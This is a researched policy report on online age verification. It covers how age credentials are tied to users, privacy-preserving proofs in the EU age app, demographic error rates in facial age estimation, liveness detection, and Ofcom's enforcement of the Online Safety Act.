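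This protects the credential only until the website accepts it. The website then has to store the result too. If it does so by flagging the account, anyone with the password can get in, however well the phone protects the proofs.

### Expiry and repeat checks

Someone who is over 18 stays over 18, so an adult's result stays true for the person who passed. The reason to let it expire is that somebody else may be using it. A child who gets hold of a three-month pass at a random point before it expires can use it for about six weeks on average, compared with half a day for a one-day pass.

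Short validity means more checks for honest users, and each check can go wrong. Suppose liveness detection wrongly rejects 4% of genuine attempts, as in the middle row of the earlier example, and that attempts are independent. The chance that an adult has at least one wrongful rejection in n checks is then

1 − 0.96ⁿ

That comes to 15% a year with quarterly checks, 39% with monthly checks and 88% with weekly ones. In practice, rejections would probably fall mostly on people with poor cameras or bad lighting, so fewer people would be rejected, but they would be rejected repeatedly.

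Young adults would have the most trouble if the service also repeated the age estimate. In the earlier worked example, a 20-year-old had a 9% chance of passing a challenge age of 25, so she would need her credit card or document almost every time.

Any adult's face will also work for a repeated estimate, but repeats make sharing more awkward. A boy using his father's account would have to fetch his father, who might not have known he was using it. If a helper has an even chance of agreeing to each request, only one child in eight would get through three repeats.

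In the EU app, the three-month limit also guards against a stolen signing key, which criminals could use to produce genuine-looking proofs for anyone. The basic design has no way to cancel an individual proof. The Commission can remove the affected provider from its trusted list, and the specification lets countries add a system for cancelling proofs if they want a faster remedy.

### What a device lock can and cannot tell

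A passkey lets a service recognise a returning device without a password. The device keeps a secret key and the service keeps a matching public one. At each visit, the service sends a random number, and the device signs that number with the secret key after the owner unlocks the device. If the owner uses a fingerprint or face, the device does the comparison itself and the service receives only the signature.

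A passkey is a good defence against a stolen password, but its signature shows only that someone unlocked the device. Many passkeys also sync between devices on one account, so a family that shares an account may share the passkey too.

In the EU app, a child who knows the adult's PIN, or whose own fingerprint is registered on the phone, can use the adult's proofs of age. The European Commission concedes that "no app can fully distinguish family members who share credentials". It accepts this as a medium risk and relies on parental controls and advice for users to address what remains.

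An adult might also set up the app on a child's phone. The lock would then let the child in, because the child is the phone's rightful user. The Commission rates this as a medium risk too, as it does the copying of proofs to another device. The app protects its keys with the phone's secure hardware where that hardware exists. The Commission decided not to exclude older phones that lack it, because their owners would then have no access to the app.

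### Comparing the face again

A service can check whether the same person has returned by comparing faces. At the age check, recognition software turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that describes it. On a later visit, the software makes a new template and measures how similar the two are. If the similarity is above a threshold, the service treats the visitor as the person who passed.

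Matching the user's face to a stored template would stop a boy who knows his father's PIN, if the software can tell them apart. Relatives are harder to distinguish than strangers, and the person who borrows a device or account at home is often a relative. Children's faces also change quickly, so a template made at 13 may no longer work well at 15. A stricter matching threshold would stop more relatives but also lock out more rightful users.

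The comparison also turns an anonymous age estimate into biometric recognition. A provider can delete the image as soon as it has estimated the user's age, but it has to keep a template for as long as it wants to recognise them. That rules out the "no-log policy" suggested as a safeguard by the European Data Protection Board, which means keeping no record of the personal data used for the check. A leaked template is also worse than a leaked password, because the user can't change their face.

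Matching a visitor to a stored template also changes the legal position. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data as data produced by technical processing that allows or confirms a person's unique identification. It prohibits using such data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Data used to confirm that a visitor matches one stored template falls within that definition even if the service doesn't know the visitor's name. The Board reminds services that, where this rule is relevant, they need both an exception and an ordinary legal basis for handling personal data.

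Consent is a doubtful exception if refusing means losing access. The Board says people who can't or don't want to use one method should have a viable alternative. But if the alternative is a password, a borrower will choose the password, and the face comparison will mostly inconvenience honest users who agreed to it.

Keeping the template on the user's phone reduces these problems. A breach at the provider then exposes no faces, and the Board favours designs in which users hold their own data and their device processes it. But the provider has to trust the phone's result, which is harder when the device lacks secure hardware. The Commission rejected continuous face scans at every use of its app because it considered them a disproportionate invasion of privacy.

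### How double anonymity works

The French data protection regulator, CNIL, has proposed what it calls a double-blind system, or double anonymity. The company that checks a user's age doesn't learn which site they visit, and the site doesn't learn who they are.

Suppose a man has a signed "over 18" statement on his phone from an age checker. When he opens an adult website, the site asks for proof and sends a new random number. He approves the request, and his phone sends a response tied to that number, so nobody can record the response and reuse it. The website checks the signature against a public list of approved age checkers without contacting the company that signed the statement, so that company doesn't find out about the visit.

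The website and the age checker could still identify him if they cooperated. Each signature is unique, so an age checker that kept copies could match the one the website received to his name. Single-use statements prevent two websites from recognising him by a shared signature, but they don't prevent this match. A zero-knowledge proof prevents it by letting the phone prove that it holds a validly signed statement without revealing the signature.

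The Board recommends that users have access to single-use credentials or zero-knowledge proofs when an age check could seriously endanger their privacy. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's age verification push raises privacy issues beyond data confidentiality* describes zero-knowledge proofs as an improvement on sharing passport copies or analysing faces, but notes that security experts quickly found other weaknesses in the EU app.

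The property that protects the man's privacy also hides sharing. If his credential produces 40 proofs for 40 different people, the website can't tell them from the proofs of 40 adults who each used their own credential. The remaining protections are that his phone asks for his approval each time and that the age checker limits how many credentials it gives him.

Zero-knowledge proofs could weaken one of those limits. A batch of 30 single-use statements allows at most 30 visits. Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app* explains that zero-knowledge proofs make such batches less necessary, because the app can generate a proof each time it needs one. Unless the app sets its own limit, a single credential could be used for any number of visits while it remains valid.

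By the European Commission's own risk ratings, its design protects privacy better than it prevents people from using someone else's proof of age. The Commission rates the remaining risk as low for tracking users across services and for an age checker and a website together identifying someone. It rates the remaining risk as medium for copied proofs, adults who pass checks on behalf of minors, and minors who use an adult's phone. Medium is the highest rating it gives any of the 24 threats it lists. The ratings assume that whoever runs the app has added all the required safeguards.

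By default, the app checks that the phone presenting the proof is near the browser that requested it. This makes it harder for an adult to approve a child's visit remotely, but an adult in the same room can still do it.

### Where the EU app stands

The app is ready for countries to adopt, but most Europeans can't yet rely on it. The European Commission's *The EU approach to age verification* dates the first blueprint to July 2025 and the feature-ready version to April 2026. Later that month, the Commission urged member states to make the app available by the end of the year, either on its own or in their digital identity wallets (*Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app*, 2026).

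The European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* lists France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland as piloting it in their national wallets during 2026. A revision in August made zero-knowledge proofs the required method, with the simpler signed statements as a fallback.

The wallets are late. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 member states would miss the 24 December deadline. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that by early December a Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, expected practically no country to meet the deadline. He expected the wallet to arrive in the first half of 2027. A separate app could avoid that delay, but the Commission is still working out the rules for approving apps and age checkers.

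Demand for the app may grow before those rules are settled. In September, the Commission proposed a law that would extend age checks to social media, app stores, games and AI services. *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026) describes the wallets as the proposal's long-term means of verification.

### How much binding is enough?

In March 2026, security and privacy scientists published a joint statement against age-check mandates. Techdirt's *438 Experts Said Age Verification Is Dangerous*, which shares their view, reports that 438 people from 32 countries signed the statement. According to the article, they warn that mandates are technically impossible to get right, easy to circumvent and likely to do more harm than good.

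AVPA (2026) replied that the scientists had judged all age checks by the worst designs, those that collect identities centrally. This is a fair answer to some of the privacy objections, since double anonymity avoids such collection, but it doesn't answer the objection about circumvention. A website that can't link two visits is less able to notice a shared credential, so the designs that best protect privacy can make circumvention easier.

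Biometric Update's *AVPA, academics, advocacy groups trade letters over age assurance tech* quotes an opposing letter's claim that carefully designed checks can "materially reduce minors' exposure" while preserving anonymity. That could be true even if many children get round the checks. But nobody has good figures for how many do, so neither side can show how large the benefit is.

The case for stronger binding has some support in privacy law. The European Data Protection Board considers a legally required check necessary and proportionate only if it is effective. Collecting data from millions of adults is harder to justify if children can easily use their parents' results. The Board also expects a check to resist "reasonably likely attempts to trick or bypass the system", which surely include a child using a parent's phone.

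However, the Board wants services to use the least intrusive measure that works, and stronger binding affects every user to stop the minority who share a pass. Suppose a million adults hold a pass and 2% of them share it with one child each. A face comparison that caught 90% of the sharing would keep out 18,000 children, but the service would have to store a million face templates, about 56 for every child kept out. If the software also failed to recognise 1% of rightful users, it would turn away 10,000 adults in each round of checks.

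The Commission's stated aim is only to prevent bypass that is remote or works on a large scale. It accepts some sharing because the app protects a "comparatively low-stakes yes/no statement", not money or an identity. This seems about right for an adult website. A lock on each use and an expiry date of a few months make casual borrowing harder, and a parent who hands over the PIN would probably find a way round a stricter system too. In a 2026 statement published by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the privacy authorities of the G7 countries say they want to limit online age checks to specific contexts, which would also leave fewer results to share.

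Account sharing is riskier where an age band decides who may talk to whom. An adult who borrows a 12-year-old's gaming account can enter chats meant for children, and an age flag that works for anyone with the password doesn't prevent that. An "over 18" credential doesn't help either, because the adult can choose not to show it.

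## Which groups are misjudged more often?

Age checks can misjudge honest users, and the risk depends partly on a user's sex, ethnicity and health. Groups can be treated unequally in three main ways. The software's age estimates may be too high or too low on average for a group, its errors may vary more within that group, or liveness detection may reject the group's genuine faces more often.

| Problem for a group | Effect on those under the age limit | Effect on those old enough |
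|---|---|---|
| Estimates run high | More get in | Fewer need a second check |
| Estimates run low | Fewer get in | More need a second check |
| Estimates are more scattered | More get in | More people above the challenge age need a second check |
| Liveness detection rejects genuine users | Little harm, since the service should refuse them anyway | More need a second check or can't get in at all |

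### Equal average errors, unequal results

The mean absolute error (MAE) ignores the direction of errors, so it can hide a tendency to overestimate or underestimate ages. Suppose the software overestimates ages in group A by 1.5 years on average and underestimates ages in group B by 1.5 years. In both groups the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3.5 years, which gives an MAE of about 3.0 years. In group C the errors average zero, but their standard deviation is 5 years.

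At a challenge age of 25, a 17-year-old passes if the estimate is at least 8 years too high. An 8-year error is 6.5 years (1.86 standard deviations) above the average error in group A and 9.5 years (2.71 standard deviations) above it in group B.

| Group | MAE | 17-year-olds who pass | 22-year-olds sent to a second check | 28-year-olds sent to a second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, estimates run high | 3.0 | 3.2% | 67% | 10% |
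| B, estimates run low | 3.0 | 0.3% | 90% | 33% |
| C, estimates more scattered | 4.0 | 5.5% | 73% | 27% |

Groups A and B have the same mean absolute error, but age estimates tend to be too high for group A and too low for group B. As a result, almost ten times as many 17-year-olds pass in group A, while more adults are wrongly challenged in group B. Group C has high rates of both errors, with the most minors admitted and more than a quarter of its 28-year-olds challenged.

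A lean and a wider scatter may have the same cause. If the software reads one group's faces less well, its estimates for that group will drift further towards the middle of the training ages, so it will overestimate teenagers and underestimate older adults. Hanaoka and colleagues' results for one of Cognitec's algorithms fit this pattern. West African women had the highest average error of any group at ages 14 to 21 and the lowest at ages 40 to 45. This could have other explanations, such as real differences in how faces age.

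### NIST's results by sex and region of birth

The August 2025 update of NIST's benchmark divides people into twelve groups by sex and six regions of birth. The table shows the share of 17-year-olds whom five algorithms estimated to be 25 or older from the immigration office photographs.

| Algorithm | Average of 12 groups | Girls, lowest and highest region | Boys, lowest and highest region |
|---|---|---|---|
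| Regula | 2.4% | 1.3% (East Asia), 9% (West Africa) | 0% (East Europe), 3% (West Africa) |
| Innovatrics, second version | 4.8% | 1% (South East Asia), 22% (West Africa) | 0% (East Europe), 6% (West Africa) |
| Incode, second version | 5.3% | 6% (three regions), 16% (West Africa) | 0% (East Europe), 4% (West Africa) |
| Yoti, third version | 6.7% | 5% (East Europe), 14% (West Africa and South East Asia) | 0.6% (East Europe), 4% (West Africa) |
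| ROC, second version | 6.8% | 0.3% (East Europe), 18% (West Africa) | 0.3% (East Europe), 8% (West Africa) |

West African girls had the highest rate, or tied for it, with all of these algorithms. The Innovatrics average of 4.8% is therefore a poor guide for a service with many West African users, since more than a fifth of 17-year-old West African girls would pass.

Girls usually pass more often than boys, but Neurotechnology's first algorithm passed 84% of West African boys and 64% of West African girls. Hanaoka and colleagues find few patterns that hold for every algorithm, so a buyer has to check the results for the version it plans to use.

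The rates for single groups are also less certain than the averages. Among 17-year-olds, the largest group has 1,563 images (East Asian boys) and the smallest has 316 (West African boys). NIST estimates its margins of error by repeatedly drawing new samples from its own results, so a group with no false positives gets a rate of 0.000 with a margin of 0.000. That margin is too narrow, because by the calculation used earlier for liveness tests, a group with no false positives in 316 images could still have a true rate of almost 1%.

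Region of birth is only a rough stand-in for ethnicity. NIST lists 34 countries in its six regions, none of them in the Americas or Western Europe. A British website therefore has to assume that the software performs about the same on a London teenager with Nigerian parents as on one born in Lagos. The regions are also broad, with South Asia running from Afghanistan to Bangladesh, and Nigeria alone has several large ethnic groups.

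### What has improved since 2024

Some of the worst results improved quickly. Neurotechnology submitted its second algorithm nine months after its first, and the share of West African boys who passed fell from 84% to 10%, but the rate for East Asian boys barely changed, from 36% to 37%. Between Yoti's first and third algorithms, the rate for East European girls fell from 19% to 5%. Such large changes suggest that much of the inequality comes from how developers build and train the software, and that they can reduce it.

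Whether the groups have become more equal depends on the measure. NIST uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. For M groups with error rates x₁ to x_M and an average rate of μ, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2M(M − 1)μ)

A value of 0 means that all groups have the same rate, and 1 means that one group has all the errors. With two groups, G is the difference between the rates divided by their sum. Rates of 10% and 2% give a G of 8/12, or 0.67. If the software improves and the rates fall to 4% and 0.5%, G rises to 0.78, although both groups are better protected and the gap has shrunk from 8 percentage points to 3.5.

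ROC's average false positive rate for 17-year-olds fell from 10.3% to 6.8% between its first two algorithms, while its Gini coefficient rose from 0.38 to 0.47. Yoti's average fell from 11.0% to 6.7%, and its coefficient did not change.

Software with high error rates can also get a good coefficient. Among 17-year-old boys, Hangzhuo AIlu's algorithm had one of the lowest values, 0.15, because it passed between 34% and 68% of each group. Idemia's second algorithm had the highest, 0.75, but passed no more than 3% of any group, so a parent from any of the six regions should prefer it. It makes more sense to compare the highest group rate first, and to use the Gini coefficient only to compare products whose error rates are similar.

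An algorithm can have the lowest error in most regions and still perform very differently from one region to another. Biometric Update reported that Regula, an identity verification company based in Latvia, ranked first for MAE across regions in its first appearance. Yet Regula's algorithm passed 9% of West African girls and none of the East European boys in the test.

Later updates show progress on average error for African faces. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in February 2026 ROC's newest algorithm had the lowest MAE for West African women (2.9 years) and men (2.5 years), but ranked only 12th and 13th for the two East Asian groups. In the May 2026 update, according to Biometric Update, Innovatrics brought its MAE below 3.5 years for East Africans of both sexes, and Cognitec cut its error for East African women.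 For the reason groups A and B illustrate, these averages don't show how many African teenagers would now pass a challenge age of 25.

### Skin tone, disability and transgender users

NIST does not measure results by skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues think skin tone can't be reliably recovered from photographs, and they expect software to respond to many other features too, such as cheekbones and eyebrows. Both points are reasonable, but as a result, a high rate for West African girls can't be traced to skin tone, face shape or any other specific cause.

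In interviews for the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026), an organisation that tests age estimators said that the estimators do less well on darker skin in low light. An academic added that nobody yet understands well how skin tone and lighting interact, or whether more training data would solve the problem. Tests on NIST's well-lit office portraits would not detect most of this effect.

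One vendor told the department that its software performed poorly for people with facial differences, disabilities or medical conditions such as Down syndrome, largely because the training data contained so few of them. The study reports neither error rates nor whether the estimates were too high or too low. An underestimate would subject an adult with Down syndrome to repeated document checks, while an overestimate could let a teenager into an adult website.

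Rare conditions are also hard to test. If a group's actual false positive rate is 5%, a tester needs about 460 seventeen-year-olds from that group to measure that rate to within two percentage points. Finding that many volunteers would be impractical for many conditions, so it is more realistic to offer people another way to prove their age, without making them fail the camera check first.

In NIST's first round, four of six algorithms made larger errors when people wore ordinary glasses. An app can ask users to take them off, but those with poor eyesight may then struggle to follow the on-screen instructions.

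NIST's breakdown is little help for transgender users because it has only two categories, male and female. Hormone treatment can change the skin and the distribution of fat in the face, so the error rate for either category may not apply to them. A document check may also be harder for someone whose card shows an old name or an outdated photograph. How often either problem leads to a wrong decision needs to be measured directly.

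### Too few pictures of children

The department's study focuses on the data behind these differences. It draws on published research and interviews with age-check vendors, their customers, public bodies, charities and academics. It cites a survey of the image collections used in age estimation research from 2015 to 2020, which found that white people made up 80% of the subjects in the collections that recorded ethnicity.

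Training data for children is even scarcer. The interviewees said existing sets of children's faces cover only tens or at most hundreds of subjects. Some vendors certainly have more, but large sets with reliable ages and proper consent are rare. NIST has many photographs of children, but developers cannot train on them.

The study considers three forms of a shared database:

| Option | Contents | Main advantage | Main drawback |
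|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test images of under-represented groups, especially children | Lowest cost and risk | Results may be hard to compare with other tests |
| 2 | Test images representing the whole population | Results that are easier to compare | May duplicate NIST's work |
| 3 | Test images for the whole population, plus training images of under-represented groups | Could improve the software directly | High cost, and greater risk of misuse |

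One participant thought a test set would need at least 15,000 people, at about £50 each, or £750,000 in total. Adding training data would multiply the number of people and the cost by roughly ten. The department concludes that consent is the only workable legal basis, and a parent would have to give it for a child under 13. It expects that no company will build such a database alone, because licence fees would probably not cover the cost.

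A test set seems the better place to start, since it would show where the software fails before anyone pays for training data. But 15,000 people are too few to compare small groups precisely. Even if all of them were children aged 6 to 17, dividing them by year of age, sex and six ethnic groups would leave about 104 in each group. A measured false positive rate of 5% would then have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so testers could distinguish it from a rate of 20% but not from 8%. They would do better to concentrate on the ages just below 13, 16 and 18.

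Vendors at the department's workshop also wanted training data, but could not estimate how much it would improve accuracy. Other interviewees warned that the gains might be small, because people age at different rates and a photograph holds limited information. More data should help most where the software is much less accurate for one group than another.

The department also considered a cheaper competition to fund new methods. It found no evidence that lack of money is the main obstacle to research, and any new method would still need representative pictures for testing.

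### Who does liveness detection turn away?

A liveness check can reject people whose age would be easy to estimate. A 60-year-old woman clearly looks over 25, but the service may never estimate her age if the software classifies her face as a picture.

There are good reasons to suspect that some groups are wrongly rejected more often, but they still need testing. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, dim light made several systems reject far more genuine users. If cameras record darker skin less well in the same light, people with darker skin could fail more often. Systems that ask for a smile, a turn of the head or spoken words may reject people with facial paralysis, a stiff neck or a speech impairment. A passive system avoids that problem, but it may have been trained on people without visible facial differences and could therefore reject people who have them.

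An overall rejection rate can hide differences between groups. iBeta's Level 1 test limits rejections to 15% of genuine users. A product could reject 60% of a group that makes up a tenth of the test participants and 10% of everyone else, and its overall rate would be exactly 15%. Testers therefore need to report the rejection rate (BPCER) separately for each group.

Most tests are too small to detect small differences in rejection rates between groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one group's rejection rate is 4% and another's is 2%, a laboratory would need about 1,100 people in each group, more than Howard and colleagues tested in total. A smaller test can still detect the more urgent problem of a group that the software rejects half the time.

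The evidence gap is most serious for children. Korshunov and colleagues found that the datasets used to train attack detectors contain almost no children, and the department's study reports a shortage of live video of faces in general. Without measurements, it isn't safe to assume that detectors reject children more often than adults. A detector could treat unfamiliar smooth skin as a sign of a screen or mask, or the smooth skin could make no difference. If children's rejection rate does turn out to be high, it will hurt teenagers who are old enough to use a social network but have no document to prove their age.

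### Does a challenge age even out the errors?

Raising the challenge age reduces false positives in every group of children, and most in absolute terms in the groups where they were most common. The table compares two challenge ages by NIST's false positive rates for 14- to 17-year-olds and by the share of adults aged 18 to 71 whom the software would send to a second check.

| Algorithm | Boys and girls who pass at 25 | Boys and girls who pass at 28 | Adults sent on at 25 | Adults sent on at 28 |
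|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 0.3% and 1.2% | 0.1% and 0.3% | 12.6% | 19.0% |
| Innovatrics, second version | 0.5% and 2.4% | 0.1% and 0.4% | 12.1% | 19.7% |
| Incode, second version | 0.6% and 3.4% | 0.2% and 1.0% | 10.0% | 15.3% |
| Yoti, third version | 0.8% and 5.6% | 0.3% and 1.4% | 9.2% | 15.2% |

For Yoti, the gap between girls and boys shrinks from 4.8 to 1.1 percentage points. With all four algorithms, girls still pass three to five times as often as boys, but so few pass that the difference does less harm.

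This improvement also means that about six more adults in every hundred need a second check, most of them presumably in their twenties and thirties. Regula's algorithm would send 88% of 20-year-olds to a second check at a challenge age of 25, and 97% at 28.

The extra burden is also unequal. In the worked example, raising the challenge age from 25 to 28 increases the share of 28-year-olds sent on from 10% to 33% in group A, and from 33% to 67% in group B. The gap between adults in the two groups grows from 23 percentage points to 33, while the gap between children in the two groups nearly disappears. With some real software, men may be sent on more often than women, like the adults in group B. Biometric Update reports that in May 2026 the false negative rate of Entrust's Onfido algorithm was 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men, both among the lowest in the benchmark.

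A service could instead set a different challenge age for each group. It would then have to ask for or guess every visitor's sex and ethnicity, and openly hold some people to a stricter test on that basis. Correcting the bias during training is a better solution because it helps both children and adults.

Vendors generally treat the second check as the answer to estimation errors. Regula tells buyers that NIST counts both the minors who would pass unchallenged and the adults who would be wrongly challenged, which are the right two numbers to look at. Biometric Update's *NIST finds biometric age estimation effective in first benchmark, coming soon* reports that, with effective thresholds, estimation could be as effective as checking the date of birth on an identity document. That may be true for keeping children out, but it doesn't address what happens to adults who fail the estimate and have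 no document.

The 2023 survey mentioned earlier found that about 9% of American adults had no valid driver's license. Suppose a license is the only second check available, and that having one is unrelated to how old a person looks. With Regula's algorithm and a challenge age of 25, about 8% of 20-year-olds would be unable to get in. With a challenge age of 28, 3% of 28-year-olds in group A and 6% in group B would be unable to get in. If people in group B were also twice as likely to lack a license, that 6% would rise to 12%.

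Britain has no national identity card, and the department notes that many people do not have a passport. It suggests the CitizenCard, a photo card endorsed by the Home Office, as an affordable alternative for young people. Offering several second checks, such as a bank record, a credit card or a document, would help more adults straight away.

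## What do regulators require, and what have they found?

Regulators have to decide how many errors an age check may make, and whether a service is also responsible when a decision is correct but benefits someone other than the person checked. This section starts with Britain, where Ofcom has published detailed guidance, fined companies and collected evidence from services that run the checks.

### What the law requires and what Ofcom advises

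The Online Safety Act requires two kinds of service to use age assurance that is "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. Section 81 has applied since 17 January 2025 to services that publish their own pornography. Section 12 has applied since 25 July 2025 to services where users post the content, if they allow pornography or material about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The Act rules out self-declared ages. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

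The recommendations to use liveness detection and challenge ages come from guidance that Ofcom must publish under section 82. Ofcom tells services what they "should" do and gives examples of what it would probably treat as a breach. Its *Part 3 guidance on highly effective age assurance* (2025) takes the same approach for services with user-posted content. A service can depart from this advice if its age check is still highly effective. For example, Ofcom says that if a service can't technically apply a challenge age, it must show that it has an alternative that prevents false positives equally well.

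Ofcom lists seven methods that can be highly effective, but using one of them, or buying a certified product, doesn't guarantee compliance. The service still has to show that its whole process works. Ofcom first asks whether this kind of check could be highly effective, and then whether it is highly effective as the service uses it.

### Four criteria without a pass mark

Ofcom judges an age check by four criteria:

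| Criterion | Meaning | What a service should do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical accuracy | The method gets ages right in laboratory tests | Know its error rates, and use a challenge age with any estimate |
| Robustness | It also gets them right in actual use | Test it in poor light and on different cameras, and act against easy ways round it |
| Reliability | Similar inputs give similar results, and the evidence is trustworthy | Monitor the software for changes, and accept only credible documents |
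| Fairness | It avoids bias between groups | Train and test it on diverse faces, and compare results across groups |

None of these has a numerical limit. Ofcom expects services to measure their false positive rate but doesn't set a maximum. It would object to a missing or low challenge age that let a "material number" of children pass, but it doesn't define that number either. Biometric Update's *‘Highly effective age assurance’ poorly defined in Ofcom consult, says AVPA* reports that the trade association AVPA complained about this in 2024 and asked for figures to measure products against.

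A numerical limit on estimation errors would make the rule easier to enforce, but only if Ofcom also specified the test subjects' ages and the pictures used. The same algorithm can pass far more 17-year-olds than 14-year-olds, so whether it met the limit could depend on who took part. The limit also wouldn't cover cases where an adult takes the check for a child.

Ofcom's example of how to set a challenge age assumes a significant risk that the software overestimates a 17-year-old's age by seven years. The software could then estimate the age as 24, so the service sets the challenge age at 25. This is a sensible rule of thumb, though real errors have no clear limit.

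Ofcom's advice on fairness is weaker. It asks services to consider whether groups get equal outcomes and whether they have equal error rates, but only the comparison of error rates makes sense for an age check. If 10% of one group's visitors and 30% of another's are under 18, the outcomes will differ even when the software makes no mistakes, because it will pass 90% of the first group and 70% of the second.

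### How far the guidance covers binding

Most of what Ofcom expects on binding comes under robustness, one of its four criteria, because binding has no criterion of its own. Ofcom is clearest about the need for the person being checked to be present. One of its examples of a probable breach is a service that uses facial age estimation but lets children upload a still image of an adult. Ofcom recommends liveness detection to address this problem, both in facial age estimation and when matching a face to a document.

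The guidance covers some methods better than others on whether the person who passes the check is the one asking for access. If a check uses an identity document, phone number, email address or credit card, the service should be able to establish that these details belong to the user, for example by sending a one-time passcode to the phone number. This expectation doesn't apply to face estimation, the method that most people use, because it involves no such details. A passcode is also limited evidence, since it shows who has the phone, and a mother can read the code to her son.

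More generally, services should act against ways round the check that are "easily accessible to children" and that children might reasonably use. Getting an older brother to take the check surely meets that description. Yet none of Ofcom's examples of poor robustness involves a live adult standing in for a child, and the safeguards against circumvention named in its July 2026 report are liveness and document authenticity checks, both of which a willing adult with a genuine passport would pass.

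Ofcom suggests repeating the check to stop children from using shared devices and accounts, but lets each service decide whether and how often to do so. For example, a website without accounts might check every unique visitor. The service must also consider whether collecting the extra data is necessary and proportionate, which gives it a defensible reason not to repeat the check.

Services may also rely on an age check that a phone, browser or app store has carried out. They remain responsible for the result, and both the original check and the transfer of its result have to be highly effective. Burt (2026), in *Aylo’s device-level age checks may not meet ‘highly-effective’ bar*, reported in September that Ofcom was investigating the device-level checks that Aylo uses for Pornhub. A device can report its owner's age correctly while somebody else is using it, so Ofcom's decision may show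 how much evidence it wants about who is using the device.

### The AVS Group case

The clearest ruling on liveness detection concerns AVS Group Ltd, a company with 18 pornographic websites. Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd’s compliance* (2025) records that Ofcom opened the case on 30 July 2025, five days after section 12 took effect, and sent the company a formal demand for information the same day. AVS didn't answer, so Ofcom widened the investigation to cover that failure. It issued a provisional decision on 10 October and gave the company 20 working days to respond.

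In its final decision of 3 December 2025, Ofcom found that from 25 July until at least 25 November, each of the websites had either no age check or one that was not highly effective. That check asked users to upload a photo and had no liveness detection, so a child could pass by uploading a picture of an adult. Ofcom ruled that this method was not capable of being highly effective, so it failed the first part of the legal test, and more accurate age estimates could not have changed that result.

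Ofcom's stated reason concerns the design of the check, so a service can break the law even if no one has shown that a particular child got in. This helps enforcement because providers often delete the images that would prove a child got in.

The next day, Ofcom (2025) announced fines of £1 million for the age-check failures and £50,000 for the failure to provide information. The larger fine covered websites that had no age check as well as the lack of liveness detection. Ofcom also set daily penalties of £1,000 and £300 if the two breaches continued.

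AVS then added age checks to all 18 websites, and Ofcom considers these checks capable of being highly effective. The daily penalty for that breach stopped at £8,000, the equivalent of eight days. The daily penalty for the missing information ran for the full 60 days and reached £18,000, bringing the total to £1,076,000.

The case was still open at Ofcom's last update, on 9 March 2026. AVS had missed the deadlines for £1,058,000 of the total, and the remaining £18,000 was due by 1 April. Ofcom was considering how to recover the money. It can also ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from a website, or to make internet providers block it. AVS changed its checks within days of the decision but didn't pay, so the threat of a block may have mattered more to it than the fine.

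Ofcom accepts the new checks as "capable of being highly effective", but that description applies to the kind of check and doesn't include a measured rate of attacks or stand-ins.

The case was part of a wider campaign. By July 2026, Ofcom had opened 23 investigations into the providers of 88 adult services and had fined seven providers, one of them more heavily than AVS. Of the 88 services, 73% had either introduced age checks or blocked British users.

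### What the July 2026 report examined

The Act also required Ofcom to report on how services use age assurance and how well it works. For the report it published on 15 July 2026, Ofcom demanded information from 32 services (19 pornography, nine social media and four dating). These services completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, compared with 3 million in the previous six months. Ofcom combined their answers with surveys, estimates of website traffic and a study that monitored the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14.

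The 32 services are not a representative sample, and the services themselves supplied most of the information about their checks. Much of it is over a year old because Ofcom asked for data up to the end of November 2025. Some services have changed their checks since then.

On average, 57.8% of the users who completed a check were assessed as over 18 or over the challenge age. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody knows how many of the users were adults. A low share could mean many children tried to get in, or that a high challenge age sent many young adults to a second check.

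### Missing safeguards

Twenty-nine of the services used facial age estimation, and just under two-thirds of those applied a challenge age. Four of the five social media services that put age checks in front of adult content had no challenge age, compared with only two pornography services, each of which used several suppliers. One told Ofcom that its software was a "no threshold model".

The services that did use a challenge age set it between 20 and 25, most often at 21. In the earlier worked example, which assumes an average error of 3 years, 14% of 17-year-olds pass at a challenge age of 21, compared with 1.7% at 25. If the average error were 2 years, 5.5% would pass at 21. A service that uses 21 therefore needs much more accurate software than one that uses 25 to keep out the same share of 17-year-olds, and Ofcom doesn't publish the error rates that would show whether these services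 have it.

Liveness detection was more common. Of the 29 services, 25 said explicitly that they used it, two more said they used video selfies, and the other two were exploring it. Ofcom counts a video selfie as a form of liveness detection, which seems too broad. A video selfie stops a child from uploading an old photograph, but under Ofcom's definition liveness detection should also recognise a recorded video.

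The count also measures only whether services have the feature, not how well it works. Ofcom found that fewer services could show systematic testing of how their checks perform once in use. Some relied on their suppliers' tests, so Ofcom now urges them to measure results themselves and to make sure that changes to the settings haven't weakened the product.

Most services didn't routinely repeat the check. Several considered repeats unnecessary or disproportionate and relied on a yes-or-no result stored with the account. Some repeated the check when they saw suspicious behaviour. Eleven services withdrew a method after repeated failures. This limits how often a child can try with different pictures, but it doesn't affect an adult who passes at the first attempt.

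### Did the checks keep children out?

The dating services are a useful test because they are meant only for adults. Two of the four had no liveness detection when they answered Ofcom, and several used face estimates without a challenge age. In December 2025, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds online visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as in May, before the new duties began. These visitors spent an average of one to four hours on each service that month, which suggests that some had got past the check.

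However, this comparison comes from panels of only 193 teenagers in May and 118 in December, so the margin of error on the change is about seven percentage points either way. The survey could not reliably detect even a halving in the number of teenage visitors.

The figures also don't show how the teenagers got in. Some may have passed without any deception, as about 40% of 17-year-olds would in the worked example with no challenge age. Others may have used a photo, an older friend or an existing account. The dating services have since begun to add challenge ages and liveness detection, which should reduce the number who pass without deception or with a photo, but not the number who use an older friend or an existing account.

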